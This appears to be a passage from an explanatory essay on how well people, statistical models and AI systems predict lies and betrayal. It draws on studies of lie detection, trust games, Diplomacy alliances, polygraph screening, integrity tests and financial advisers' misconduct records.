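Suppose that 100 of 1,000 statements are lies. The judge will detect 47 of the lies, but she will also call 351 of the 900 true statements lies. Her overall accuracy is 60%, higher than the 54% from the laboratory, but only 47 of her 398 accusations, or about 12%, are correct.

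The same arithmetic shows how little such a suspicion should affect a decision to trust. Suppose that 25% of partners will betray, and that a judge's suspicion of betrayal is as informative as a typical judgement that someone is lying. If she suspects a partner, the risk of betrayal rises from 25% to about 29%. If she does not, it falls to about 22%. If trusting is worthwhile whenever the risk is below 50%, she should trust him in both cases.

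Suspicion should raise the estimated risk of betrayal from 25% to 50% only if betrayers arouse it three times as often as honest partners do. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people judged 47% of lies to be lies, but also 39% of truths, so a judgement of "lie" was only about 1.2 times as likely for a lie as for a truth. At that ratio, six judges would all have to suspect the same partner to bring the estimate to 50%, and their mistakes would have to be unrelated. But friends who compare impressions of a newcomer are likely to be misled by the same nervous manner.

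These examples assume that how common lies are does not affect how well people judge truths and lies. Bond and DePaulo doubt that this holds outside the laboratory. People become more suspicious where they expect to hear lies, and liars who can choose their targets will approach the people who trust them most. But more suspicion would not necessarily improve judgement. In studies where judges recognised more of the lies, they tended to recognise fewer of the truths, mainly because some groups of judges were more suspicious than others.

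Truth-default theory also justifies believing people in everyday conversation better than it justifies trusting someone who stands to gain from a lie. According to the theory, people lie mostly when the truth would keep them from getting what they want. A stranger selling an investment has a stronger motive to lie than a stranger giving directions, so the low rate of lying in ordinary conversation is a poor guide to the seller's honesty. But his motive doesn't distinguish him from an honest seller, who also wants the sale.

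### Questions, details and evidence

Some methods raise accuracy at detecting lies to around 70%, according to a summary in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025). Most of these methods are designed to make liars easier to tell from honest people.

One method is to ask questions that a liar has not prepared for. In an experiment that Feijoo Fernández and Halty describe, half the participants planned to buy gifts at a shopping centre. The other half planned to leave a memory card with illegal material there and used a shopping trip as their cover story. Both groups gave equally detailed answers when interviewers asked what they intended to do. But the honest participants gave longer answers when asked how they had planned the trip, a question both groups found less predictable.

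The liars had prepared what to say about their intention but not about the planning behind it. People who really plan something also tend to think about what might go wrong. In a similar experiment, groups of honest participants mentioned possible setbacks and how they would divide up the work more often than groups of liars did. The researchers warned that these signs might be specific to that task.

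Detail can also mislead interviewers, because liars sometimes prepare more detailed answers than honest people give. When researchers asked people about a coming trip, those who had invented the trip gave more details about its general purpose than those who were really going. The liars had expected that question and rehearsed an answer. They gave less detail than the truth-tellers about transport, which they had not expected to discuss.

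Other methods look at the kind of detail a person gives. The verifiability approach is based on the idea that honest people want others to check their story, so they mention details that can be checked, such as a named witness or a card payment. Liars prefer details that sound convincing but can't be checked. A related approach looks for complications, the small difficulties that often come up in real events and that people tend to leave out of invented ones.

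Interviewers can also use evidence strategically by holding back what they know. A suspect who does not know that a camera filmed him in a building may deny having been there, which contradicts the footage. This works only if the interviewer already has some evidence. According to truth-default theory, evidence and confessions are the two best ways to detect a lie. This fits research cited by Bond and DePaulo, in which people described how they had discovered lies. They rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Usually they found out days, weeks or months later from physical evidence or other people.

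This is a problem for a trustor, who needs to know before she takes the risk. The betrayal itself has left no evidence yet, but planning it may have. Granhag suggests that investigators could look for traces of planning, such as a suspect's web history, and use them in the interview. A lender can likewise check whether a borrower has the job he says will pay for the repayments, but a borrower with a real job may still decide to keep the money.

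Even 70% accuracy may not be enough to change a trustor's decision. Suppose a test correctly identifies 70% of betrayers and 70% of honest partners, and that 25% of partners will betray. A partner who fails the test then has a 44% chance of betraying, which is below the 50% at which a trustor in the earlier example should refuse. If only 10% of partners will betray, the chance is 21%. With a base rate of 25%, the test has to be right about 75% of each group before a failed test raises the risk to 50%.

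### AI as a lie detector

Computer programs can apply some of these methods to text without an interviewer. In an earlier study that Loconte and colleagues describe, programs analysed transcripts of interviews with unexpected questions. The best version was right 77% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary judges and 59% for experts. An accuracy of 77% would be just enough to change a decision in the example above. But programs trained on one kind of lie often do poorly on another, and their accuracy ranges from about 60% to 90% depending on the material.

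General-purpose language models not trained specifically to detect lies have done about as well as people. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four such models 700 statements, half of them false. The statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. The models were right in 54.6% of 39,200 judgements. Two of them, GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024, so newer models may do better. The more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6 did outperform the others, but not by enough to raise the average much.

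Markowitz and Levine also tested whether psychological theories would make the models more accurate. They told the models to apply one of seven theories of deception and, in half of the runs, supplied relevant passages from the theory's main publications. The passages made no difference. Accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59% across the theories and was highest for the approach that looks for details and complications.

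The theories had little effect on the models' ability to tell lies from truths, but a much larger effect on how readily they accused people of lying. Models instructed to apply truth-default theory called 88% of statements true, while those instructed to apply the verifiability approach called only 32% true. A company that bought such a system could therefore get many more accusations, or far fewer, by rewording the instructions.

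Accuracy also varied with the material. On one set of interviews about cheating, models that followed a theory about face-to-face deception were right only about 30% of the time. Reversing every verdict would have given about 70% accuracy, so the interviews evidently contained useful information that the models interpreted the wrong way round. Markowitz and Levine report that language models in other researchers' work were nearly 80% accurate on court testimony but little better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), a comparison of language models on three collections of lies and truths, cautions that it is often unclear whether deep learning systems recognise deception or rely on statistical shortcuts. A shortcut that works on one collection of court cases may fail on another.

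A good lie detector would be of little use if people ignored it. Loconte and colleagues had 373 people read ten statements each about events such as car accidents and surgery, some of which contained lies. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI system, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. The researchers made the system right either 54% or 89% of the time. Participants learned its accuracy and then gave their own verdict on the same scale.

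Participants especially resisted accusations. When the system classified a statement as a lie, their own ratings were on average 19 points more trusting on the 100-point scale. When it classified a statement as true, their ratings were only 5 points more suspicious. They also moved further from the system's accusations when its confidence was higher.

Part of this last result may come from how the researchers measured disagreement. A participant who ignored the system and rated everything near the middle of the scale would be 45 points from a very confident accusation but only 5 points from a hesitant one. Since participants also leaned towards belief, they would seem to resist confident accusations most, even if the system's confidence had no effect on them.

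The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss. Loconte and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a more honest rating than a randomly chosen lie. The accurate system scored 0.90 by itself, but participants who used it scored only 0.76. Those who used the inaccurate system scored 0.57, not significantly better than the system's own 0.54. The accurate system's advice helped people, but they would have done better to follow it every time. Yet they tended to rate their own performance slightly above the system's.

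The researchers suggest that people also hesitate because accusing someone of lying can have bad consequences. Dunning and colleagues found a similar reluctance in trust games. Loconte and colleagues cite other research in which people who chose to see an algorithm's verdicts were more willing to make an accusation when it classified a statement as a lie than people who saw the verdicts without asking. This may be because people who consult a lie detector are already looking for a justification to accuse someone.

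### When a promise means something

A listener can also treat a promise as evidence by asking how often people keep promises of that kind, without trying to judge whether the speaker is sincere.

The economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested the effect of promises in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), using the die game that the French researchers later borrowed. When trustees could send the trustor a written message before the game, more trustors relied on them and more trustees rolled the die, even though the messages were free to send and nobody could enforce them. Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by saying that people feel guilty when they disappoint others' expectations, and a promise raises those expectations. People may also simply dislike breaking their word.

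In the French version, trustees who made no promise rolled half the time, so relying on them earned the trustor €5 on average, the same as the sure payment for not relying on them. Trustees who promised to roll did so 71% of the time, so relying on them earned about €7.10 on average.

Among the contestants that Belot and colleagues studied on Dutch television, the odds of sharing were about seven times as high for those who volunteered a promise as for those who made none. The odds ratio for an ordinary judgement that someone is telling the truth is 1.46, so a viewer would have learned much more from whether a contestant volunteered a promise than from whether the contestant seemed sincere.

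A promise seems to lose most of this value when someone asks for it, since few of the contestants who promised when the host asked kept their word. This may be because people who intended to share had already said so, rather than because the question made anyone less honest. Someone who demands a promise from everyone will get one from nearly everyone, and can no longer tell who would have offered it freely.

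The wording of a promise can also help predict whether it will be kept. Uyanga Turmunkh, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder studied a British game show with similar rules in *Malleable Lies* (2019). They reasoned that many people who plan to take all the money would rather not tell an outright lie, so they choose words they can defend afterwards. A contestant who says "I will split" and then steals has lied. If she says "I want us both to go home happy", she can claim that she did want that, and if she says "I'll split if you do", she can claim that she doubted her opponent. The researchers therefore separated explicit statements from implicit ones, and unconditional statements from conditional ones. Contestants whose statements were implicit or conditional were less likely to share the money.

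## Predicting betrayal by a partner with a record

People often know how the person asking for their trust has behaved before. A lender may know that a borrower repaid the last loan, and a player may remember what a partner did in the previous round. Past conduct ought to be better evidence than a face or a promise, because a trustee has to give up money to honour trust but can look honest for free.

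### What one observed choice adds

Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, measured how much a single observed choice helps prediction. They paired 94 students for a game with the same rules as the final of the Dutch game show. In each round, both players chose "Split" or "Take All" with $10 at stake. Every pair played at least two rounds.

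Later, 422 online participants guessed what each player had done in Round 1. The first group knew only the player's identification number. The second group also knew the player's gender, the third saw a photograph, and the fourth watched a silent video of two or three seconds, filmed just before the player chose. Participants earned more money for better guesses.

In Round 1, 70 of the 94 players split, or 74.5%. The raters recognised 59.8% of the players who split and 44.8% of those who took all, so they were right about 56% of the time:

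0.745 × 59.8% + 0.255 × 44.8% ≈ 56%

Guessing "Split" every time would have scored 74.5%. The raters also could barely tell defectors from cooperators. They suspected 44.8% of the defectors and 40.2% of the cooperators, which gives a d′ of about 0.12.

Schniter and Shields call the predictions better than chance because three of the four groups, those that knew or could see a player's gender, were slightly able to tell who would split from who would take all. Gender was informative because 86% of the women split, compared with only 61% of the men. Raters who saw a photograph or video were no more accurate than those who only read a gender label. The raters also didn't make full use of gender. Guessing that every woman would split and every man would take all would have been right more than 60% of the time, though always guessing "Split" would have been right more often.

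The raters then learned what each player and that player's partner had done in Round 1, and guessed what the player did in Round 2. All four groups became more accurate. They expected more cooperation from players in pairs where both had split, and less from everyone else. This fits a simple rule that Schniter and Shields propose: players who took all will do so again, and players who split will split again unless their partner took all.

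Splitting in Round 1 was still only a weak guarantee of splitting in Round 2. The number of players who split fell from 70 to 50, so at least 20 of those who had split in Round 1 took all in Round 2. Some of them were probably retaliating. Since 24 players took all in Round 1, up to 24 others had just lost their share to a partner, so retaliation could account for the whole fall.

Others may have noticed that the game was probably about to end. A second round was certain, but a third had only a one-in-four chance. A player who took all gained $5 in either round. Doing so in Round 1 put at risk a $5 share in Round 2, while doing so in Round 2 put at risk a $5 share in a round that would probably not happen.

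The raters had read these rules and may have allowed for them. After seeing that 74.5% of players split in Round 1, they predicted that 58.8% would split in Round 2, and 53.2% did. But they had also predicted 58.7% for Round 1, so perhaps they kept to their first estimate of how cooperative people are.

In Round 2, the raters who could see the players were more accurate than those who could not, mainly when one of the two partners had taken all. Schniter and Shields found this only by searching the data afterwards. If it holds up, it would mean that people read a face better when they already know what the person has done.

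### Learning over many rounds

As people play more rounds, their partner's conduct becomes by far the strongest influence on their trust. Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025), in *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, combined 68 studies in which more than 8,000 people played repeatedly with the same partners. They measured learning as the change, in standard deviations, from a trustor's first investment in a partner to the last, and compared it with the share of the multiplied money that the partner returned.

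Their estimates imply that investments held steady when a partner returned about 42% of the multiplied money. Investments fell by more than one standard deviation when a partner returned nothing and rose by about 0.2 standard deviations when a partner returned half. People therefore seem to want more than their money back. If the experimenter triples an investment, a partner who returns a third of the total repays it in full, but investments would slowly decline at that rate.

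The results did not differ significantly with the players' age or gender, the number of rounds, or whether players who kept their money in a round learned what their partner would have returned. Such information did correct people's cynicism in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's video experiment, but each trustee there was new. Someone who meets the same partner again can often find out more by risking a small sum.

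These results call for caution because Duncan and colleagues could get the data they needed from only 83 of 148 eligible articles, and one of their checks suggested that journals may have favoured studies with larger effects.

A partner's reputation can slow this learning. In 13 of the studies, players received information about a partner's character before they began, such as a story about something good or bad the partner had done. A bad reputation cut the effect of the partner's actual conduct to about a third. When such a partner returned nothing, investments fell by 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 when players had no particular expectations. When the partner returned half, investments rose by 0.2 standard deviations instead of 0.5. A good reputation had no significant effect on learning.

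The smaller fall makes sense, because people who invest little from the start have little left to withdraw. The smaller rise means that an honest person with a bad reputation has to behave well for longer to win the same trust. Duncan and colleagues suggest that people who expect betrayal avoid the partner and so have less chance to learn. However, nearly all the partners in these studies returned half of the money or less, so the results provide little evidence about how people respond to generosity from someone they were warned about.

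First impressions from photographs may also persist after people see how a partner behaves. Rezlescu's participants mostly ignored faces once they saw a clear record, but Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *The Joint Effect and Mechanism of Facial Trustworthiness and Social Value Orientation*, found that a partner's face kept influencing what people learned from the partner's behaviour. They also found that surprises changed people's expectations less as the game went on. Giving little weight to one odd result after many normal ones is sensible if a partner's character is fixed, but dangerous if the partner has been waiting to betray them.

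In many of these experiments, the researchers set the partner's behaviour in advance, so the partner cannot wait for a better moment to betray. In *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*, for example, fair partners returned money in 75% of rounds and unfair partners in 25%. Each return therefore triples the odds that the partner is fair. A trustor who starts with even odds and sees three returns in a row can be 96% sure that the partner is fair (odds of 27 to 1). A record is very good evidence here, but only because the unfair partners don't try to look fair.

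### When a clean record proves nothing

Bayes' rule shows how much a trustor can learn from a clean record, meaning a series of rounds in which the trustee always honoured trust. Let *h* be the share of trustees who are honest. If honest trustees always have a clean record and betrayers have one with probability *c*, then

probability of honesty = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *c*)

The length of the record affects the result only through *c*, because a careless cheat is less likely to get through ten rounds without a slip than through one. The table starts from a population that is 75% honest and shows how sure a trustor can be after a run of good conduct.

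| Rounds of good conduct | Betrayers behave well half the time | Betrayers behave well 90% of the time | Betrayers wait for their moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 86% | 77% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 84% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90% | 75% |

A patient betrayer behaves exactly like an honest person until the end, so *c* is 1 and a clean record doesn't change the estimate. Such a record rules out only people who would have cheated earlier.

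The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom and colleagues showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) why a selfish player would put off betrayal. In their model, each player sees a small chance that the other is not purely selfish and will return cooperation for cooperation. A selfish player then gains by encouraging that belief.

Suppose a trustor and a trustee play the earlier $10 game 20 times. Whenever the trustor sends the money, the trustee has $40 to split or keep. Honest trustees always split it. The others are opportunists who want as much money as possible. Once a trustee has kept the $40, the trustor knows he is an opportunist and never sends him money again.

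In round 20, an opportunist keeps the $40 because he has no later round to lose. In round 19, he could keep $40 and earn nothing afterwards. But he splits, because that earns him $20 at once and $40 in round 20 if the trustor still trusts him, for a total of $60. The same reasoning applies in every earlier round, where he has even more to lose.

If 75% of trustees are honest, the odds always justify sending the money. In a group of 100 trustees, all would then behave perfectly for 19 rounds, and 25 would keep the money in the last. A trustor who had watched 19 faultless rounds would face the same 25% risk in the last round as if she had just met her partner.

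Suppose only 10% of trustees are honest, too few for anyone to risk $10 in a single round. In a long game, the trustor can still send money early on, because the opportunists have a reason to behave. Near the end, some of them have to start cheating. If they all kept splitting until round 20, the trustor would still think that only 10% were honest and would refuse to send money in that round, so the opportunists would have no reason to wait until then to cheat.

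In round 19 of the model, opportunists split just often enough that a trustor who sees a split is exactly 50% sure of an honest partner. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a split in that round is therefore twice the share of honest trustees. The trustor needs that chance to be at least one half, so at least a quarter of the trustees still in the game must be honest. Each additional round left to play halves the required share. With four rounds left, one in 16 is enough, and with ten left, about one in 1,000. In the example with 10% honest trustees, nobody cheats during the first 16 rounds.

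A partner's record can therefore be an excellent guide to the next round but useless for predicting the last. A trustor who predicts in round 5 that her partner will split in round 6 is certain to be right, whatever his character. This fits Hardin's account of trust, since an opportunist honours trust as long as he wants the relationship to continue.

The same reasoning applies when the stakes change. Suppose one round in the middle is worth ten times as much as the others, so the trustee can split $400 or keep it all. An opportunist earns $200 more by keeping it than by splitting it, so he would need at least nine more ordinary rounds to make waiting worthwhile. Similarly, a clerk who has handled small sums honestly for years may have shown only that he wouldn't risk his job for a small sum.

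People don't follow this model closely. In an experiment with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, players saw how a partner had behaved throughout an earlier series of games. According to the model, this should have made cooperation less common, because players had little left to learn about the partner's character and the partner therefore no longer had a reputation to protect. But cooperation remained about as common as among players who saw no history. Players who had rarely cooperated before became more cooperative, even when the partner's history was fairly poor.

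A looser explanation is that players return cooperation for as long as it seems worth the risk, then start defecting and never cooperate again. Such a player may not have planned the betrayal, but a partner who relies on a clean record is still betrayed.

### Defection near the end

If selfish players wait until the end to betray their partners, it helps a trustor to know when the end will come. Trustors seem to use this knowledge, since Duncan and colleagues cite research in which people invested less in the last rounds when they knew the total number of rounds.

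Duncan and colleagues' own analysis gives weaker support. Other things equal, investments fell by about 0.6 standard deviations more over the course of a game when the partner was a live person than when it was a computer program. They attribute this to the end of the game, because a person may become more likely to betray as the last round approaches, while a program with a fixed rule does not.

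But the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from almost zero to 1.2. If the approaching end were the cause, investments should also fall further when players knew the game's length than when they didn't. They fell less, though the difference was not significant. Players may also be reacting to earlier cheating rather than anticipating more.

Sending money can still be worthwhile for a trustor who knows the last round has come. When 75% of partners are honest, sending $10 in that round earns $15 on average. But if she plans to stop early, an opportunist has less reason to wait. If he expects her to refuse in round 20, he gains most by cheating in round 19, and if she foresees that, she will stop even sooner. If both look far enough ahead and no trustees are honest, she will never send any money.

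### Friends and traitors in Diplomacy

In the game of Diplomacy, players have time to become friends before one of them attacks. The game has no fixed last round, so they can't use its approach as a warning. Niculae and colleagues collected 249 games, with about 145,000 messages, from two websites. Each season, in which players negotiate and then submit their orders, lasted nine days on average, so an alliance could go on for months.

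The researchers counted an alliance as a stable friendship only if it included mutual support over at least three seasons, with no gap longer than five seasons. The hostile acts that marked a betrayal could be invasions or support for the friend's enemy, and whoever attacked first was called the betrayer. The researchers matched each betrayal with a friendship that had lasted about as long and was at a similar stage of its game, but never ended in betrayal.

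They needed this matching because betrayal was less likely after a longer record. Friendships ended 35% of the time after two seasons of mutual help and 23% of the time after ten or more, a drop of only about a third. Part of that drop may occur because players who have been allies for ten seasons may have less of the game left in which to attack.

Niculae and colleagues looked for warning signs in the messages after allowing for the length of the friendship. In friendships that would end in betrayal, the betrayer wrote more positively than the victim and used fewer words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter". In friendships that lasted, the two players were about equal. In one game, Austria called Germany's proposal for a joint campaign "a perfect plan", thanked him warmly and then invaded his territory.

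The betrayer also tended to be slightly more polite, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers' web page about the study, *Curse your sudden but inevitable betrayal!*, states the result more strongly, describing the betrayer as "much more positive and polite". Magazines then warned their readers about overly polite people.

Treating politeness as a warning sign would fail just before the attack, when a warning mattered most, because the pattern then reversed. According to the web page, betrayers and victims did not differ four or more seasons before the betrayal. Later, the betrayers were more polite than their victims. In the final season of apparent friendship, the betrayers suddenly became less polite and more positive, while their victims became more polite, made more requests and planned further ahead.

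The lack of any early difference suggests that many betrayers had not yet decided to attack, although they may have hidden their plans well. Niculae and colleagues also consider whether the victim's behaviour hastened the betrayal. A player who keeps making plans and asking for favours may wear out an ally's patience. Their data cannot show whether the decision to attack changed the betrayers' language, or whether a failing friendship led to both.

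The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict from a season's messages whether a friendship would end in betrayal. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. The correlation between its predictions and the outcomes was 0.14, the same as the average correlation between how trustworthy people look and how trustworthy they are.

A model that flagged 55% of the seasons from friendships that ended in betrayal and 41% of the seasons from those that lasted would fit both figures. If a friendship had a 35% risk of betrayal, a flag from such a model would raise the estimated risk to about 42%. The model used no information about the positions on the board, so a player who combined its predictions with that information might do better.

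A second model, applied only to friendships that ended in betrayal, predicted which season was the last before the attack. It also did better than chance. Its published scores imply that roughly one in four or five of the seasons it flagged was correct, compared with one in seven for seasons picked at random. Because these friendships lasted about seven seasons on average, around a third of false alarms would fall within two seasons of the end by chance. Niculae and colleagues report that 39% did, a small difference that may mean the signs sometimes appear early.

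Niculae and colleagues write that their model succeeded at predicting betrayal where the victims failed. The comparison is unfair to the players because the researchers only inferred their expectations from their moves. A player who foresaw an attack could have withdrawn her support or struck first. If she struck first, the data would record her as the betrayer. The data therefore could not count intended victims' correct forecasts as successes. The study shows that the messages contained faint signs of betrayal, but not that people are unable to notice them.

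### Suspecting lies as they arrive

*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, 2020) describes a study in which Diplomacy players labelled 17,289 messages during the game. The sender of each message marked whether it was meant to be truthful, and the receiver marked whether it seemed truthful. A computer model that used the conversation and the balance of power between the players predicted lies nearly as well as the players did. This comparison is fairer than the one with the victims in the earlier study.

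*Should I Trust You?* (2025), which uses the same messages, counts only 842 lies, about 5% of the total. A player who believed every message would have been right about 95% of the time, but could still have lost the game because of the lies. If players had detected lies and wrongly suspected true messages at the average rates in Bond and DePaulo's review, only about 6% of the messages they suspected would have been lies.

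The lies could also look like ordinary planning. In one exchange, Russia told Turkey which units he would move, said he could attack Austria the following turn, and asked for support. Russia had marked these messages as lies, but Turkey sincerely agreed to help. Turkey could not have detected the deception from the wording, since an honest ally would have made the same request.

Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023), in *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, asked whether how a player negotiates explains who gets believed. They used sentences that senders in the same games had meant truthfully, so any suspicion was a false alarm. Online workers marked whether each sentence contained reasoning, friendliness or information about somebody's moves. These strategies were not enough to predict whether the receiver would trust the message. One reason may be that most of them were too common to distinguish one player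 from another, since 79% of the sentences checked for reasoning contained it and 65% of those checked for friendliness were friendly.

Even if neither players nor programs can identify lies reliably, a program might still help by warning players when to think twice. The tool in *Should I Trust You?* looks for proposals that would tempt a player into a move that benefits the other side. Its designers want it to catch as many lies as possible, even if it often flags honest messages. Suppose it caught 90% of the lies and flagged 30% of the honest messages. If 5% of messages were lies, only about 14% of its warnings would be right.

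That may be a good enough reason to spend a minute checking the map, but it would be a terrible reason to attack an ally. The break-even reasoning for trust applies to warnings too. A player who can easily check should accept many false alarms to avoid losing a city, while one who would have to end the alliance needs a warning that is much more likely to be right.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss some betrayals. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), which compares human players with the Diplomacy-playing AI system Cicero, points out that betrayers often prepare their attack on the board while hiding their aims in careful wording, without telling an outright lie. Although orders are secret until everyone has submitted them, all players can see where the armies are. An ally who moves his armies next to an undefended city is in a position to take it, however friendly his messages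 are.

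## Screening for betrayal at work, in credit and in court

A Diplomacy player has to judge an ally from his messages and moves. Employers, lenders and courts make similar forecasts about thousands of people, often with far more at stake. They can also use trained examiners, questionnaires and records of earlier cases, so they ought to predict betrayal better than a player.

### Polygraph tests for spies

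A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily processes while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from the recording whether the answers are true. The US Department of Energy has used polygraphs to look for spies among its laboratory staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the evidence for this practice.

A National Research Council committee found that polygraph tests about a specific incident, such as a theft, distinguish lies from truth much better than chance. Its accuracy index can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest person's, so guessing would score 0.5. The median in the laboratory data was 0.86.

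To illustrate screening, the committee imagined giving a better test, with an index of 0.90, to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If the chart scores follow the usual bell curves, that index corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8, compared with about 0.24 for people who judge lies without equipment.

| Cut-off | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
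|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

At the first cut-off, 16% of loyal employees fail. Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, about 200 loyal employees fail for each spy caught. The second cut-off classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. To catch eight spies with only eight loyal employees failing, a test would need a d′ of about 4.

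Doctors also screen for uncommon diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The committee knew of no such test for spies. Even if a second polygraph's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 256 loyal employees would still fail both, along with about six spies. The committee therefore advised agencies that use the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. Investigating 200 people to find one spy may be worthwhile if the spy is selling weapon designs, but a laboratory that dismissed everyone who failed would lose much of its staff.

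Real screening is probably less accurate than the example. All 57 studies that the committee used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. Someone who took a file yesterday knows he is lying when he denies it. Screeners have to ask vaguer questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee may not be sure of the answer. A trained spy may also know how to alter his bodily responses. When agencies test job applicants, they must also predict future spying from quite different past conduct, such as drug use.

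The committee accepted that polygraphs may deter spies and prompt confessions because people believe the machine works. The same belief could lead officials to relax other precautions once an employee has passed. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) updated the review in *Current Status of Forensic Lie Detection With the Comparison Question Technique* and concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the 2003 findings still stood.

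The Department of Energy later reduced the number of employees covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people raises the share of spies among those who fail if the spies are concentrated in the group tested. If all ten spies in the committee's example worked in a sensitive group of 2,500, eight of them and about 400 loyal employees would fail at the first cut-off. Only about 2% of those who failed would then be spies, though that is four times the original share.

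### Questionnaires about honesty

Theft and other misconduct by employees are much more common than spying, so an equally accurate test should produce fewer false alarms for each offender it finds. Many employers give job applicants an integrity test, a questionnaire that asks about attitudes to dishonesty, past misdeeds or related personality traits.

The early evidence for integrity tests looked strong. In *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993) combined 665 correlations and estimated that test scores correlated at .41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, though a supervisor may give a high rating to a capable employee who steals. They concluded that the tests also predicted theft, disciplinary problems and absenteeism. In their report *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, they added that the tests predicted disruptive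 behaviour in general better than they predicted theft alone.

*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) applied stricter rules for including studies and found a much weaker relationship between test scores and job performance. The average correlation was .27 in studies by test publishers and .12 in studies by other researchers.

Test publishers did much of the research and left a good deal of it unpublished. A company that sells a test has a reason to release only the studies in which it worked. That would raise the average reported result even if the company conducted every study honestly. The gap between publishers' results and other researchers' results doesn't prove that this happened, since publishers may have studied different tests or had better access to employers.

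In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012), Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt objected that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence. Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that they had checked the older studies they could obtain, and only about 30% met their criteria. Harris, Jones and colleagues responded for the publishers in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012), pointing out that even the stricter analysis had confirmed a meaningful relationship between test scores and misconduct.

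The strength of that relationship depends on who reports the misconduct. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of .42 when employees reported their own misconduct, .15 when researchers used employers' records and .11 when other people reported it. Suppose 25 of 100 applicants would steal if hired, and an employer turns away the 25 with the worst scores. At a correlation of .42, the employer would turn away about 13 of those who would steal. At .15, it would turn away about eight, only about two more than if it had chosen at random.

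The higher figure probably overstates the correlation, because people who admit past thefts on an integrity test may also be more willing to admit later ones to a researcher. The lower figures are probably too low, because records include only the thefts that employers discover. If the true correlation were .42 and employers caught a random one in five of the thieves in this group, the correlation with their records would fall to about .17. The true value could therefore lie almost anywhere between the lower figures and the higher one.

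### Advisers who have already cheated

An employer or client can also check whether someone has broken trust before. In the United States, anyone can look up a financial adviser's disciplinary history in a database run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used it to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted an event as misconduct only if it was resolved against the adviser. Such events included criminal convictions, regulators' penalties and customer disputes that ended in a payment. The median payment was $40,000.

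In an average year, 0.6% of advisers had a new case of misconduct. Advisers with an earlier case were about five times as likely to have a new one, even compared with colleagues at the same firm in the same county and year. Between a quarter and a third of offenders, depending on how the researchers counted, had offended more than once. If cases had occurred at random, about 2% of offenders would have had more than one.

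The risk fell slowly. In the first year after a case of misconduct, 11% of advisers had another. About 4% did in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth, which was still more than twice the average. The first-year figure may be inflated because a single scheme can lead to complaints from several customers over many months, but that is less likely to explain a new case nine years later.

These figures imply that among 1,000 advisers, about 73 have a record, and two of those will have a new case within a year. About four of the 927 with clean records will too. A client who ruled out every adviser with a record would avoid about a third of the misconduct and still have 93% of advisers to choose from, though about 97% of those ruled out would have had no new case that year. The odds ratio for advisers with a record, relative to those without, is about 7, compared with 2.19 for players who talked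 before a prisoner's dilemma.

Not every case is a betrayal, since an adviser may recommend an unsuitable investment out of ignorance. Unsuitable investments come up in about a quarter of the complaints, and fraud in only 7%. But Egan and colleagues found much the same pattern when they counted only clear dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised activity.

A past record is also less useful for predicting misconduct in some occupations than in others. Egan and colleagues compare advisers with American doctors, about 1% of whom face a malpractice case each year. More than half of doctors are eventually involved in one, so a past case does little to distinguish one doctor from another. Misconduct is more concentrated among advisers, only about 8% of whom have ever committed it.

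Many clients apparently never check advisers' misconduct records. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those find another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that employ more people with similar records. Misconduct is more common in counties with older and less educated populations. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms depend on customers who don't know that the records exist or can't interpret them.

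### A borrower's face and words

On peer-to-peer lending websites, individuals lend to strangers after reading their requests, some of which include a photograph. *Trust and Credit* (Duarte, Siegel and Young, 2012) found that borrowers on one such site who looked more trustworthy were more likely to receive a loan. They also had better credit scores and defaulted less often.

This is some of the better evidence that photographs can predict behaviour outside the laboratory. But it does not show that facial features reveal honesty. Borrowers choose their own photographs, and one who can afford a good suit may both look more trustworthy and find it easier to repay.

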